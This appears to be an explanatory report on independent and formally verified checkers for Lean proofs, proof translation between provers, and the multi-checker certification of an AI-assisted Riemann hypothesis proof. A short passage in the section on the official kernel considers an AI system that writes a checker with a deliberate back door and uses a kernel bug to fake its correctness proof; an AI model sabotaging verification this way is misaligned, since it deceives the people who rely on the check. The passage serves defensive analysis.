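Con-leche is faster than the official kernel, although verified software often runs more slowly than the program it replaces. De Moura reported in October that con-leche needed 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel to check all of Mathlib, and finished in about 100 seconds with eight threads. The gap had widened by late November, when the Lean Kernel Arena listed 17.0 minutes of processor time for con-leche and 33.7 for the official kernel. The Arena calculates these times from instruction counts, so they don't show the benefit of multiple threads.

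Con-leche accepted none of the Arena's 97 invalid proofs and declined to give a verdict on three of them. It accepted 144 of the 150 valid proofs and declined the other six. Two of those six are tiny files that number their entries in an unusual way, and nanoda declines them too. A third is an 863-megabyte file named Cedar, which both nanoda and the official kernel accept. Con-leche may therefore give no verdict on a valid proof, and this would not be a reason to doubt the proof.

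### The official kernel checked the proof

Con-leche's guarantee depends on a correctness proof that an AI wrote and Lean's official kernel checked, even though bugs in that kernel were the reason for wanting a verified checker.

If the correctness proof exploited a kernel bug, the kernel would have accepted it whether or not con-leche was correct. Con-leche would then be one more unverified checker, like nanoda, but it would not necessarily have a bug. It would accept a false theorem only if its code had a soundness bug, the kernel had wrongly accepted the proof that no such bug exists, and somebody submitted a file that exploited con-leche's bug.

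A kernel bug is unlikely to hide a fault in a checker by accident. When someone tries to prove that a faulty program is correct, the proof normally gets stuck at the fault, and the author notices. A kernel bug would hide the fault only if the proof happened to run into the bug at the same place. The more serious possibility is that an AI system writing both the checker and its proof could deliberately leave a weakness in the code and use a kernel bug to "prove" that the weakness isn't there. The two failures would then no longer be independent.

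A fair amount of evidence counts against both possibilities. The official kernel now rejects all 97 invalid proofs in the Arena, so a correctness proof that used one of those bugs should fail when someone rebuilds it with a current version. The kernel bugs of July and August also required input that ordinary Lean text would not produce. Reviewers can search con-leche's source for code that sends definitions straight to the kernel. Breitner, who supervised the work, had still not seen an unprompted exploit by December.

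Other checkers may provide stronger evidence. The Lean Kernel Arena's valid files include a 669-megabyte export named con-leche, which 27 of the 36 entries accept, including nanoda and lean4lean. Seven others declined it or ran out of time, and the remaining two rejected it but also reject many other valid files. One of the 27 is kiota, which Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes as a kernel written from scratch and "not a nanoda fork". Kiota works out a type's computation rules itself instead of trusting the ones in the file, a precaution nanoda once lacked. The export probably includes con-leche's correctness proof, but the Arena gives only the file's name and size. If it does, a kernel bug that the proof relied on would have to exist in all the programs that accept the file. Con-leche also accepts it, but this adds no evidence because a checker with a back door could easily accept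 a bad proof about itself.

Anyone who doubts the proof can export it and run nanoda or another checker on it, so they don't have to rely on the official kernel. They should also read the theorem. If its definition of "model" were so loose that every environment had one, the theorem would be true but useless, and all 36 checkers could still accept it. Reading the simpler consequence, that con-leche never accepts a proof of False, would help because that statement mentions only the program and False, not models.

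### Con-ron and errors in the compiler

The theorem is about con-leche's source code, but the computer runs the output of Lean's compiler, which relies on Lean's runtime and its library for very large numbers. The reference-count bug that Selsam found in August was in this runtime, so even a perfect proof about the source code would not have ruled it out.

Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and called the result con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron refines con-leche's checking algorithm, which means roughly that con-ron accepts a file only if the algorithm would. According to Lean (2026), Aeneas has other serious users, including a Google team that verifies low-level Rust code with it, so a mistake in the tool might also be discovered in other projects.

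An attacker trying to get a bad proof past both programs through a compiler or runtime error would need an error that affects the Lean version and the Rust version in the same way. De Moura considers this very unlikely. For example, the overflowing reference count would not affect con-ron, because con-ron does not run on Lean's runtime. Nor would a mistake in how the Lean compiler translates one particular operation. The two programs still share some risks. Lean's standard toolchain and the Rust compiler both rely on LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components, for the last stage of producing machine code. If both programs run on one computer, faulty hardware could also affect both.

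Con-ron deliberately follows the same algorithm as con-leche, so using both adds no protection against mistakes in the checking rules. An error in con-leche's correctness proof would affect both programs, and the official kernel checked the proofs about both. Con-ron is the faster of the two, checking Mathlib in 9.6 minutes.

### The verification of lean4lean

Carneiro's project, lean4lean, is older and more ambitious. De Moura describes it as a formal account of Lean's type theory and a proof that the checker implements it. In August 2026 the consistency proof still did not cover inductive types, where the Collatz bug was.

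In October, de Moura expected the verification to be complete within a few months, which would give Lean three verified kernels. By December 3, the theory was rumored to be finished, but Breitner says the work was not yet published because only AI had done it. Showing that the program follows the theory is a further task.

Finishing lean4lean's correctness proof would still be worthwhile now that con-leche exists. Lean4lean is so close to the official kernel that a proof about its methods would also be good evidence about the kernel's methods, which most Lean users rely on. A proof about con-leche gives much less information about the official kernel. Lean4lean's proof would also be by a different person and take a different approach. Each checker could then check the other's correctness proof, and an attacker would have to do more work to fake both guarantees. But both proofs would still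 depend on similar assumptions about set theory.

### Changing the logic without losing the proof

A correctness proof applies to one exact version of a program. Under the kernel renovation plan, the developers are revising Lean's logic to make checkers easier to write. Arthur Adjedj, who raised the related case after the Collatz bug, has submitted several of the changes. De Moura reports that Breitner reviews them, makes the same changes in con-leche and repairs its proof each time.

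This gives the developers a test they didn't have when their move to Lean 4 introduced soundness bugs. If a proposed rule would make the logic contradictory, nobody will be able to repair con-leche's proof, and the developers should find out before the rule reaches users. A bug in the C++ version of the change could still get through, because the proof covers only con-leche's code.

Adjedj is also working on even simpler kernels. A simpler kernel makes it easier for people to confirm that its intended rules are right, which is useful with or without a correctness proof.

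### What the lake check command runs

Lean 4.35.0 added the command `lake check`, which exports a project and rechecks it inside a sandbox. By default it uses only the official kernel, which runs in a separate program without the rest of Lean. The option `--inadvisably-no-sandbox` turns off the sandbox.

With the option `--paranoid`, the command also runs nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, as well as a second build of the official kernel with a hardened memory allocator. The allocator is the code that hands out memory, and the hardened version is designed to make the program stop if memory is corrupted, instead of silently giving a wrong answer. The times below are the Lean Kernel Arena's figures for Mathlib from late November.

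| Program | Language | Correctness proof | Minutes for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | None | 33.7 |
| Official kernel, hardened memory allocator | C++ | None | – |
| Nanoda | Rust | None | 16.0 |
| Lean4lean | Lean | Not yet published in full | 40.3 |
| Con-leche | Lean | Yes, if the set theory is consistent | 17.0 |
| Con-ron | Rust | Yes, that it follows con-leche's algorithm | 9.6 |

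The five times total just under two hours of processor time, about three and a half times as much as the official kernel needs alone. That is little computing time for an important result. The command only rechecks proofs, so it does not replace the comparator, which also compares the theorem with a trusted statement.

Very large projects are harder to check. De Moura mentions a proof of the general Courtade–Kumar theorem with more than 50 million lines, and proposals for libraries of over a billion. If time and memory grew in proportion to the number of lines, the five programs would need about a month of processor time for a billion lines, and the official kernel alone would need about 4 terabytes of memory, compared with 9.9 gigabytes for Mathlib. De Moura accepts that the present method will not work at that size. The Lean FRO is working on more compact export files and on incremental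 checking, which would let external checkers recheck only the parts that have changed.

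## Provers built on a smaller logic, and moving proofs between provers

All the programs that `lake check` can run follow the rules of Lean's logic. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a report on a large mathematical collaboration in Lean, points out that independent implementations can guard against programming mistakes in the kernel. They help less when several programmers get the same intricate rule wrong, as happened when both the official kernel and nanoda lacked a test on propositions. A prover with a simpler logic has fewer such rules, but someone first has to move the proof into that prover without changing what the theorem means.

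### How an LCF prover makes theorems

Robin Milner designed the programming language ML about 50 years ago to support proof assistants such as his own, LCF. ML's abstract types allow only a few trusted functions to create a theorem, and in LCF these functions are the rules of inference. One rule takes the theorems s = t and t = u and returns the theorem s = u. A tactic can be long and full of mistakes, but it has to call these functions to obtain a theorem. The prover can therefore discard each step after carrying it out.

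Paulson (2025) recalls in *50 years of proof assistants* that Cambridge LCF, a later version, never caught on because nobody liked its logic. The design survived in provers for higher-order logic (HOL), including HOL4, HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL. Statements in this logic can be about functions and properties as well as individual objects. Expressions have types, as in Lean, but a type can't depend on a number or any other value.

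John Harrison's HOL Light has an especially small kernel. *FASiM* (2020), a paper on verifying analog circuits, puts it at about 400 lines of OCaml. The kernel has ten rules of inference, three axioms and two ways of making definitions. Four of the rules are about equality, one evaluates a function, two substitute for variables and for types, and three handle assumptions and equivalent statements.

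Even "true" is defined in HOL Light, as an abbreviation for the equation f = f, where f is the function that returns its input. To prove "true", the prover gets this equation from the rule that everything equals itself, then uses the definition to replace the equation with "true".

### Paulson's case for a smaller kernel

In July 2026, after the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, Paulson argued that provers such as Lean and Rocq build far too much into their kernels. He borrowed Bertrand Russell's line that postulating what one wants has "the advantages of theft over honest toil". Lean's kernel postulates inductive types, and the Collatz bug was in how it handled them. Several of Rocq's bugs came from recursive functions and pattern matching in its kernel. In set theory or higher-order logic, people can derive all of these from a few basic principles.

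Blanqui and Gontard (2026), in *Aligning HOL-Light and Rocq libraries formally*, describe how HOL Light obtains the natural numbers this way:

1. An axiom supplies an infinite type, with a function that never gives the same output for two different inputs and that misses at least one value.
2. HOL Light picks a missed value to represent zero and uses the function as the successor.
3. It takes the smallest collection that contains zero and the successor of each of its members.
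4. It proves that the collection isn't empty, which allows the kernel to introduce a new type that matches it.

Induction is then a theorem, because a property that holds for zero and passes from each number to the next must hold throughout the smallest such collection. HOL Light defines lists and trees similarly, as parts of a general type of trees. The code that does this is outside the kernel, so if it skipped a check, as Lean's kernel did with the phantom argument, the proof would fail or the user would get the wrong type, but no contradiction would result.

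Paulson says he isn't sure why type theories like Lean's don't derive recursion too. One reason is that their types can contain values. In Lean, a list of length 2 + 2 and a list of length 4 have the same type because the kernel can calculate that 2 + 2 = 4. If the rules for addition were only theorems, users would have to convert between the two types explicitly. Breitner's tool lean-inductive-models derives Lean's inductive types from a few basic ones, but it proves the computation rules as theorems, so some of this automatic calculation would be lost.

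A kernel that calculates also allows much shorter proofs. Blanqui and Gontard note that HOL Light records even the renaming of a variable as an explicit step. Replacing a function call with its result can take a long proof in HOL Light, but takes one step in a kernel that treats the two as equal.

Paulson also blames stored proofs for large kernels, saying that only systems with proof objects seem to need everything in the kernel. This is less convincing, because Metamath stores complete proofs and its checkers can still be tiny. Lean's kernel is large mainly because its logic has built-in inductive types and needs a lot of calculation, and discarding the proofs would not change that.

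The best argument for storing proofs is that readers may not trust the author. In a mailing-list discussion with Isabelle developer Makarius Wenzel, Tjark Weber pointed out that Isabelle source files, called theories, "are not actually machine-checked proofs". A theory can contain program code, so checking one from an unknown author carries the same risk as building a Lean source file. A file of proof terms with no executable code avoids this risk. LCF provers can also record proofs when someone needs them, so users who accept the large files can have both a small kernel and an independent check.

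### Soundness bugs in Isabelle and the HOL provers

Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness, and says that Isabelle has had more bugs than those two, though still few. The recollections of HOL's developers support him. On a mailing list, Homeier (2007) recalled that Ray Toal had discovered a bug that let him prove a false equation, because a rule for substituting types mishandled some assumptions. Konrad Slind recalled that someone had found another bug by reading the kernel's source closely. Slind could think of no others between that one and about 1991.

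Isabelle's most serious known bug was in its check on definitions. Isabelle lets users define one constant differently for different types, and its kernel must ensure that no definition is circular. In 2015 Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu found that the check did not follow dependencies through type definitions, so a constant could depend on itself by way of a type, which led to a contradiction. Kubota, in another message to Isabelle's users, calls the bug a flaw in the logical kernel and quotes Tobias Nipkow, one of Isabelle's creators, as saying that it "endangers the very core of what we are doing". The developers extended the check to types in the 2016 release. The bug qualifies Paulson's argument, because deriving everything from definitions is safe only if the kernel checks the definitions correctly.

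The abstract type of theorems is also only as secure as the programming language. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014), by Hales, mentions an OCaml feature that can defeat the type system and another that allowed someone to edit a theorem after proving it. Mark Adams, replying to Schmalz (2012) on the Isabelle mailing list, wrote that he could prove False in HOL Light with about five lines of ML and leave no trace in the prover's state. He was fairly sure that all existing HOL systems except his own, HOL Zero, still had known weaknesses in the code that displays theorems. Hostile authors are therefore a problem for HOL Light, as they are for everyday Lean, because proof scripts are programs that run beside the kernel.

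These counts don't allow a precise comparison with Lean. Stérin's and Selsam's searches used AI to look for bugs in checkers for Rocq and Lean, whereas people found most of the HOL bugs through ordinary use or by reading the code. A 400-line kernel has less code to search, but much less effort also went into searching it.

### Candle: a proof down to the machine code

Candle is a clone of HOL Light whose soundness proof covers the machine code the processor runs, according to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*. This removes most of the software beneath the kernel from the trusted base. CakeML is a dialect of ML with a precise mathematical definition and a verified compiler. *Candle* (2025), by Abrahamsson, Kumar, Myreen and Sewell, gives the full account.

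Harrison had taken an earlier step in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*. Because of Gödel's theorem, HOL can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so Harrison proved two related results. HOL with an extra axiom about sets proves that HOL is consistent, and ordinary HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent. The second result is useful even though it omits that axiom, because almost all implementation bugs in HOL provers had involved variable renaming, and these would cause a contradiction with or without it. But Harrison verified a mathematical model of the kernel, which had no formal connection to the program that people run.

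Candle's proof makes that connection in three stages:

1. At the level of source code, users can call the kernel's functions but can't create theorems in any other way. For each function, the proof establishes that valid inputs give valid outputs. Every theorem the system produces therefore follows from the rules, whatever code the user runs.
2. The interactive part of Candle reads the user's input, checks it, compiles it and runs it. The proof shows that this never leads to a type error while the program is running, which the first result needs.
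3. The compiler's correctness theorem carries both results over to the machine code. The program may stop early if it runs out of memory, but it still won't output an invalid theorem.

The proof assumes that there is a set theory strong enough to interpret higher-order logic, which it needs to show that whatever follows from the rules is true. It also assumes that the machine code is loaded correctly and that the processor and the output code behave as described. HOL4, an unverified prover, checked the proof. Con-leche rests on similar assumptions about set theory, but its theorem covers only the source code.

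The guarantee applies only to what Candle prints on one special output channel. Users can print any text, including text that looks like a theorem, and can change how Candle displays real theorems. The kernel therefore has its own printing function, whose output is hard to read but unambiguous. It includes the theorem's logical context, so a reader can see the definitions and axioms. According to CakeML's page, this output goes to the same place as ordinary output by default. Someone running an untrusted author's proof should redirect the kernel's output, because the author's code could otherwise print a convincing imitation beside it.

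Existing proofs may need to be adapted or translated before a verified prover can run them. In 2022 Candle ran most of the files that HOL Light loads at startup, but its developers had to adapt some of them and were still working on the files that didn't run. Candle can't run a Lean proof unless someone translates it.

### Why translation is possible in principle

Werner's translations between set theory and type theory, which Hales cites as reassurance about Lean's logic, also explain why theorems can move between provers with very different foundations. Type theory can represent a set as a tree, with a type of labels and, for each label, a smaller tree that represents one of the set's members. The axioms of set theory then become statements about trees, which type theory can prove with some help from classical axioms. The reverse translation interprets each type as a set, as con-leche's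 correctness proof does. For Lean's higher universe levels, this requires inaccessible cardinals, which are sets so large that the usual axioms can't prove they exist.

HOL Light's higher-order logic is weaker than the logics of Lean and Rocq. With suitable axioms, Lean and Rocq can prove every theorem of HOL Light, but some of their theorems have no proof in HOL Light. Most ordinary mathematics doesn't need this extra strength. One theorem that does is the consistency of higher-order logic, written as a claim about whole numbers. Lean can prove it because Lean has sets large enough to interpret higher-order logic, but HOL Light can't, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

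Such a translation may also have little practical use. A theorem about trees that represent real numbers doesn't help someone whose library defines real numbers differently, and a reader may not recognize what it means.

### From HOL Light to Rocq through Dedukti

Programmers have written translators between particular provers since the late 1990s. *Translating HOL to Dedukti* (2015) cites work from 2006 on importing HOL proofs into Isabelle and work from 2010 on importing HOL Light proofs into Rocq. Most of the early prototypes are no longer maintained, according to *Encoding Lean's Type Theory in Dedukti* (Blanqui and Vaishnav, 2026). Eight provers would need 56 one-way translators to cover every pair, but only 16 if each had one translator into a common language and one out of it. Dedukti is such a language. Users describe a logic by declaring its symbols and the rules for treating expressions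 as equal, and Dedukti can then check proofs in that logic.

Blanqui and Gontard used this route to move HOL Light's Multivariate library to Rocq. The library contains over 20,000 theorems on subjects such as topology and real and complex analysis. HOL Light took two and a half hours to check and record the proofs, which filled 135 gigabytes. Translating them through Dedukti took a little over an hour and produced 91 gigabytes of Rocq files. Rocq then took 21 hours to check those files on a computer with 32 threads and 128 gigabytes of memory.

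Rocq checks every step again, so a mistake in the translators can't make an invalid proof pass. A mistake could still change the statement, so someone has to read the theorem as it appears in Rocq. They also have to check the axioms, because imported axioms can make the receiving prover inconsistent even if both provers were sound before. The translation needs three axioms: functions are equal if they always give the same output, statements are equal if each implies the other, and a form of the axiom of choice. Each is familiar to HOL Light users, but together they contradicted Rocq's logic until its developers changed it in version 8.0, partly so that people could use such axioms.

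The translated theorems are at first about a copy of HOL Light's natural numbers, which the Rocq file introduces through axioms. To get a theorem about Rocq's own natural numbers, someone has to prove that these numbers satisfy the same axioms, a step Blanqui and Gontard call alignment. They automated much of this step for inductive types and recursive functions, and also aligned the real numbers, n-dimensional spaces and limits.

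Some differences in meaning remain visible after translation. Every type in HOL Light has at least one member, but Rocq allows empty types, so a statement about all types can be true in HOL Light and false in Rocq. The translation therefore restricts such statements to types that come with a member. The translated theorems are correct but don't cover empty types, and a Rocq user who needs that case has to prove it separately.

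### Moving proofs out of Lean

Lean's proofs are harder to move because its kernel treats many expressions as equal without a proof. For instance, it treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, which Rocq does only for a separate kind of proposition called SProp. Gaëtan Gilbert's importer uses SProp to read Lean export files into Rocq, where Rocq's kernel checks them. But Rocq's standard library and its main mathematical library don't use SProp, as Blanqui and Gontard note, so an imported theorem is hard to use with the rest of a Rocq user's work. The import would still provide a second check of the proof.

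Blanqui and Vaishnav propose moving Lean proofs to other provers through Dedukti. A tool called Lean4Less first rewrites a Lean proof into a smaller version of Lean's logic. Where Lean's kernel would silently treat two expressions as equal, the rewritten proof justifies the step explicitly, which makes it longer. A second translation converts the result to Dedukti, and they prove that it turns well-typed expressions into well-typed ones. In September 2026 they had only begun to implement this second translation, so nobody has yet used the full route to translate anything close to the size of Mathlib.

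A Lean proof could still be correct if its import into Dedukti failed. No program that always finishes can recognize every equality in Lean's logic, and Lean's kernel and Dedukti may fail to recognize different ones. Someone would have to find where the import failed and work out whether a limitation of the software caused it or Lean's kernel had accepted an invalid step.

### Formalizing the theorem again with AI

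Instead of translating a huge proof into a second prover, someone could ask an AI system to formalize the theorem there from scratch. Hales reports that AI has completed such projects in various provers. In January 2026 Josef Urban described 130,000 lines of formal topology that AI had produced in two weeks in a prover based on set theory. They cover large parts of a standard textbook and are about one-hundredth the length of Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

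A second formalization gives stronger evidence than a translation in one respect. If the first proof works only because of a bug in Lean, the AI has no valid argument to formalize in the second prover and would need a different bug there to succeed. The new proof can also use the second prover's own library and methods, which avoids the enormous files produced by spelling out another system's steps.

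The two theorems no longer have a formal connection, so no program has confirmed that they mean the same thing. The provers' libraries may also define the same word differently. An AI system that misread the paper once may misread it again. For example, it could leave the same condition out of a definition in both provers, and both kernels would correctly accept the results.

One way to keep the connection is to translate only the statement and its definitions, align them with the second prover's library, and have the AI find a new proof there. The statement is usually a tiny part of the whole, so this would avoid most of the work that Blanqui and Gontard faced. For the classification of finite simple groups, however, it would still mean aligning thousands of lines of definitions. The AI might fail because the second prover's library lacks the necessary background, so failure would be only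 weak evidence against the original proof.

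## The Riemann hypothesis: one AI-written proof put through several checkers

The Riemann zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + ... when the real part of s is greater than 1, and mathematicians extend it to every complex number except 1. The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that the extended function equals 0 only at its trivial zeros (−2, −4, −6 and so on) and at points whose real part is 1/2.

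The hypothesis limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Maier notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that thousands of published results assume it. It is also the theorem Alice wanted to put to her oracle. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that people had named proving it more often than any other challenge as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

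On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released the proof he had found with Claude. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) counts 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. The accompanying four-page note did not contain the proof. Alpöge said he had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument and did not want to post an enormous unreadable document. He gave its length as more than 250,000 pages. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he later said this was a joke and the real figure was about 60,000.

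The announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut. Alpöge denied that the debut explained the timing, but Anthropic, his employer, clearly stood to gain from the result. Readers therefore had to judge the theorem from the code alone, without relying on the people or the AI that produced it.

### The first day of checking

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, began checking the code on the day of the release. The table shows the results he recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). A dash means he gives no time.

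| Finished on November 20 (UTC) | Check | Result | Worry it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:43 | Compile the source files | All 175,187 modules compile without errors | The code only resembles a proof |
| – | List the axioms behind the five main theorems | Only the three standard axioms | Part of the proof is missing or assumed |
| – | Compare the compiled library files with the official ones | All 8,700 files are identical | Someone has altered Mathlib |
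| About 18:17 | Send every module through the official kernel again | Accepts all 175,187 | A result skipped the kernel the first time |
| 19:05 | Run nanoda on the export file | Accepts, after 28 minutes on 80 threads | Only the official kernel makes some mistake |
| 21:19 | Run con-leche on the export file | Accepts, after about 3 minutes on 64 threads | The checking rules or Lean's logic are unsound |
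| 21:19 | Compare the statements with con-leche | All five match | The code has changed a definition |
| About 21:55 | Run lean4lean on the compiled files | Accepts all 175,187 | The official kernel's C++ code has a slip that lean4lean did not copy |

The export file is 62 gigabytes unpacked. Sutherland put it online with a digital fingerprint, so other people could confirm that they had the same file and check it without building anything. They still needed about 50 gigabytes of memory for con-leche and 100 for the comparator.

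Some checkers failed at first for reasons unrelated to the proof's validity. The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 declined the file because they didn't support one of its inductive types. A newer version of con-leche accepted it, so the guarantee depends on the newer code also having a correctness proof. Lean4lean reached its default step limit in five modules that contain long calculations, and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit.

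The official kernel was much slower on the export file because it uses only one thread. At 22:05 UTC it had not returned a result. The comparator had approved the statements and axioms, but its kernels had not finished. According to Maier, these runs were still going on the morning of November 22. Yet *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the certification that the Lean and Mathlib communities published on November 21, lists the official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the exported proof. It may be referring to someone else's run.

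The official kernel had already accepted every compiled module, so the missing verdict mattered less. Hostile code can influence compiled files, as Hanson's malformed number did, but by then nanoda and con-leche had also accepted the inert export file.

### Reading the statements

Volunteers prepared a challenge file that contains the five statements and imports only Mathlib. The comparator and con-leche's comparison mode, which have separate code, both confirmed that Alpöge's theorems match this file, including every definition the statements use. His first theorem is therefore exactly Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis.

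Mathlib states the Riemann hypothesis in one line. If ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then s has real part 1/2. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests what each condition does by removing it. Without the condition on negative even numbers, the statement is false, because ζ(−2) = 0.

The formal statement includes the condition that s is not 1 because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, and the zeta function has none at 1. Mathlib's construction happens to give it a value of about −0.977 there. David Loeffler's first formal version of the hypothesis lacked the condition, and Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the value had been 0, that version would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. Since it isn't 0, the condition makes no difference.

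Robin's inequality provides another test of the definition. Under this inequality, the sum of the divisors of every whole number n above 5,040 is less than e^γ · n · ln(ln n), where γ is about 0.577. Mathematicians already knew that this is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Maier reports that Alpöge's proof, combined with an existing formalization, yields the inequality, and that the result passed a full comparator run. Someone who distrusts Mathlib's zeta function can read this much more elementary statement instead. The successful run also suggests that the official kernel accepted an export containing the Riemann proof, because the inequality's proof depends on it.

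Three of the five theorems concern Dirichlet L-functions, which mathematicians use to study primes in arithmetic progressions. Each function replaces the numerators in the zeta function's sum with a repeating pattern of numbers. For example, the pattern 1, 0, −1, 0 gives 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + ⋯. Under the generalized Riemann hypothesis for these functions, every zero with real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part 1/2.

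Alpöge's release supplied its own wording for these three statements. The challenge file had to use the same wording for the comparison to succeed, so a match couldn't establish that the wording was right, and a person had to read it. For example, the word "strictly" matters because the pattern 1, 0, 1, 0 gives ζ(s) · (1 − 2⁻ˢ), and the second factor is 0 at infinitely many points with real part 0. A statement that included those points would be false.

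As with the misstated versions of Fermat's Last Theorem, a mistake that made a statement false would be noticed, but one that left out zeros the hypothesis should cover might not be. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein links to an explanation of why all five theorems are stated correctly. The communities' certification covers only the Riemann hypothesis itself.

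### The certification of November 21

The communities published their certification at 13:55 UTC, 21 hours after Sutherland's compilation finished. It answers the four questions that Buzzard had posed nine days earlier:

1. The statement is correct. It belongs to Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people had reported success, and their builds reproduced the same export file.
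3. The code proves that statement, as the comparator and con-leche both confirmed.
4. The proof is valid. The certification names the official kernel, con-leche and con-ron, and adds that several third-party checkers in different programming languages also accepted the export.

The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the certification, which expresses "full confidence" in the proof. Nobody had yet written out the argument in a form that mathematicians could referee.

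On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted an unfinished 940-page proof of the generalized hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) says that within about eight hours, several people reported problems that AI models had helped them find. The draft was readable but had no formal proof to settle whether those problems were fatal, whereas several kernels had already checked the unreadable code Alpöge released.

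### A condition that is always true

One critic, Nielsen, read down from the main theorem, found that a condition meant to express a fact about geometry was defined as "true", and concluded that the code proved only a tautology. Schiller (2026) confirmed the observation in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* but rejected the conclusion.

Schiller explains why with the example of a certificate that has two parts, a proof of "true" and a proof that 5 = 2 + 3. Someone can take out the second part and use it as a proof that 5 = 2 + 3. The first part adds nothing, but it doesn't weaken the second. In the same way, if a sound kernel accepts a proof term for the Riemann hypothesis, the hypothesis follows from the axioms, however odd some of the intermediate definitions look.

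Schiller spent 52 hours compiling the archive on a machine with 20 cores, then traced the 1,478,219 definitions, theorems and other items that the main theorem depends on. The proof creates the trivial fact and passes it along, but Schiller found no step that takes it apart to draw a conclusion. Schiller does not claim that the geometric part can be removed, and did not examine all of Nielsen's objections.

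An odd step can still be a reason to look for a kernel bug. Schiller also searched the source for ways around the kernel and found two calls that send declarations straight to it. Kumar submitted the faulty definition in his Collatz disproof this way, but here the calls only copy existing theorems under new names. The archive uses Lean 4.33.1, the version that accepted Trail of Bits' few-line "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. That proof needs native evaluation, and Schiller found none in the archive's files.

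### The 76,000-line version

On November 25 Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. It comes in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and a readable edition of about 300,000 lines. Artificial Wasteland found that the file with the release's own statements is byte-for-byte identical in all three versions.

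Rubinstein checked the original and the compact edition on computers at the University of Waterloo. By November 21 he had compiled the original, listed its axioms, rechecked every module with the official kernel and run nanoda, all without errors. On November 26 he reported that the compact edition had passed the same kinds of tests and a full comparator run. The comparator run took five hours, and six kernels accepted the proof: two builds of the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. Rubinstein's computers didn't allow the comparator's sandbox, so he ran the comparator without it, but Sutherland got the same result with the sandbox on.

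In this run, the official kernel checked an exported proof of all five theorems. The rewriting also gives some protection against a hidden exploit, because an exploit in the original would have had to survive a complete reorganization of the code and a move to a newer version of Lean. The protection is limited because Claude worked on both versions and Sernau's team started from the first version.

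The two versions also use different versions of Mathlib. Sutherland found that the top-level definitions agree but some definitions beneath them differ, and he had not formally checked that the two are equivalent. Artificial Wasteland compiled 32 small theorems about the statements against both versions, which makes an important difference less likely but doesn't rule one out.

### How far mathematicians have understood the argument

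Alpöge's note did little to help readers understand the proof. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, an expert said the Lean code was the only reason to take the claim seriously. A few days after the release, Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*).

The outline is now fairly clear. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the Lean code, divides the argument into three stages:

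1. Results from number theory give a one-sided bound on certain sums over prime numbers. The proof uses long chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum up to x, the chain has about √x of them.
2. A zero with real part greater than 1/2 would leave a trace in those sums that is incompatible with the bound, so no such zero exists.
3. The zeta function has a symmetry that pairs each nontrivial zero on one side of the line with another on the opposite side. Since there are none on the right, there are none on the left.

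The difficulty is in the first stage, since the last two use familiar methods. Rubinstein's working guide, written with the help of three AI systems, grew from 164 pages on November 21 to 265 the next day. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, but reduces that inequality to thirteen assumptions that it does not prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), dated December 2, likewise gives a short derivation that leaves the crucial arithmetic estimate unproved.

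*On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) presents an argument of more than 550 pages that follows Sernau's shorter arrangement. It relies only on published mathematics and does not refer to the Lean code, so referees can examine it in the traditional way. However, the Lean checks do not certify Liu's text. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen arguing that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. Alpöge avoided that problem by publishing no written proof, but anyone who now writes one could face it.

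Axiom Math's *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026) extends the method to a family of larger number systems, such as the numbers a + b√2 with a and b rational. The extension relies on three results from the literature, and a Lean proof covers the steps from those results to the main theorems. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on December 1 to hear Thorne explain the original proof. In under two weeks, people have gone from almost no understanding of that proof to an outline and a full draft.

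### What the checks had in common

All of the checkers follow the rules of Lean's logic, so a contradiction in those rules could have led them all to accept a proof of a false statement. Con-leche's correctness proof addresses this risk, as long as the set theory it assumes is consistent. The checkers also all take Mathlib's definitions as given, so people have to rely on the experts who read those definitions and on tests such as Robin's inequality.

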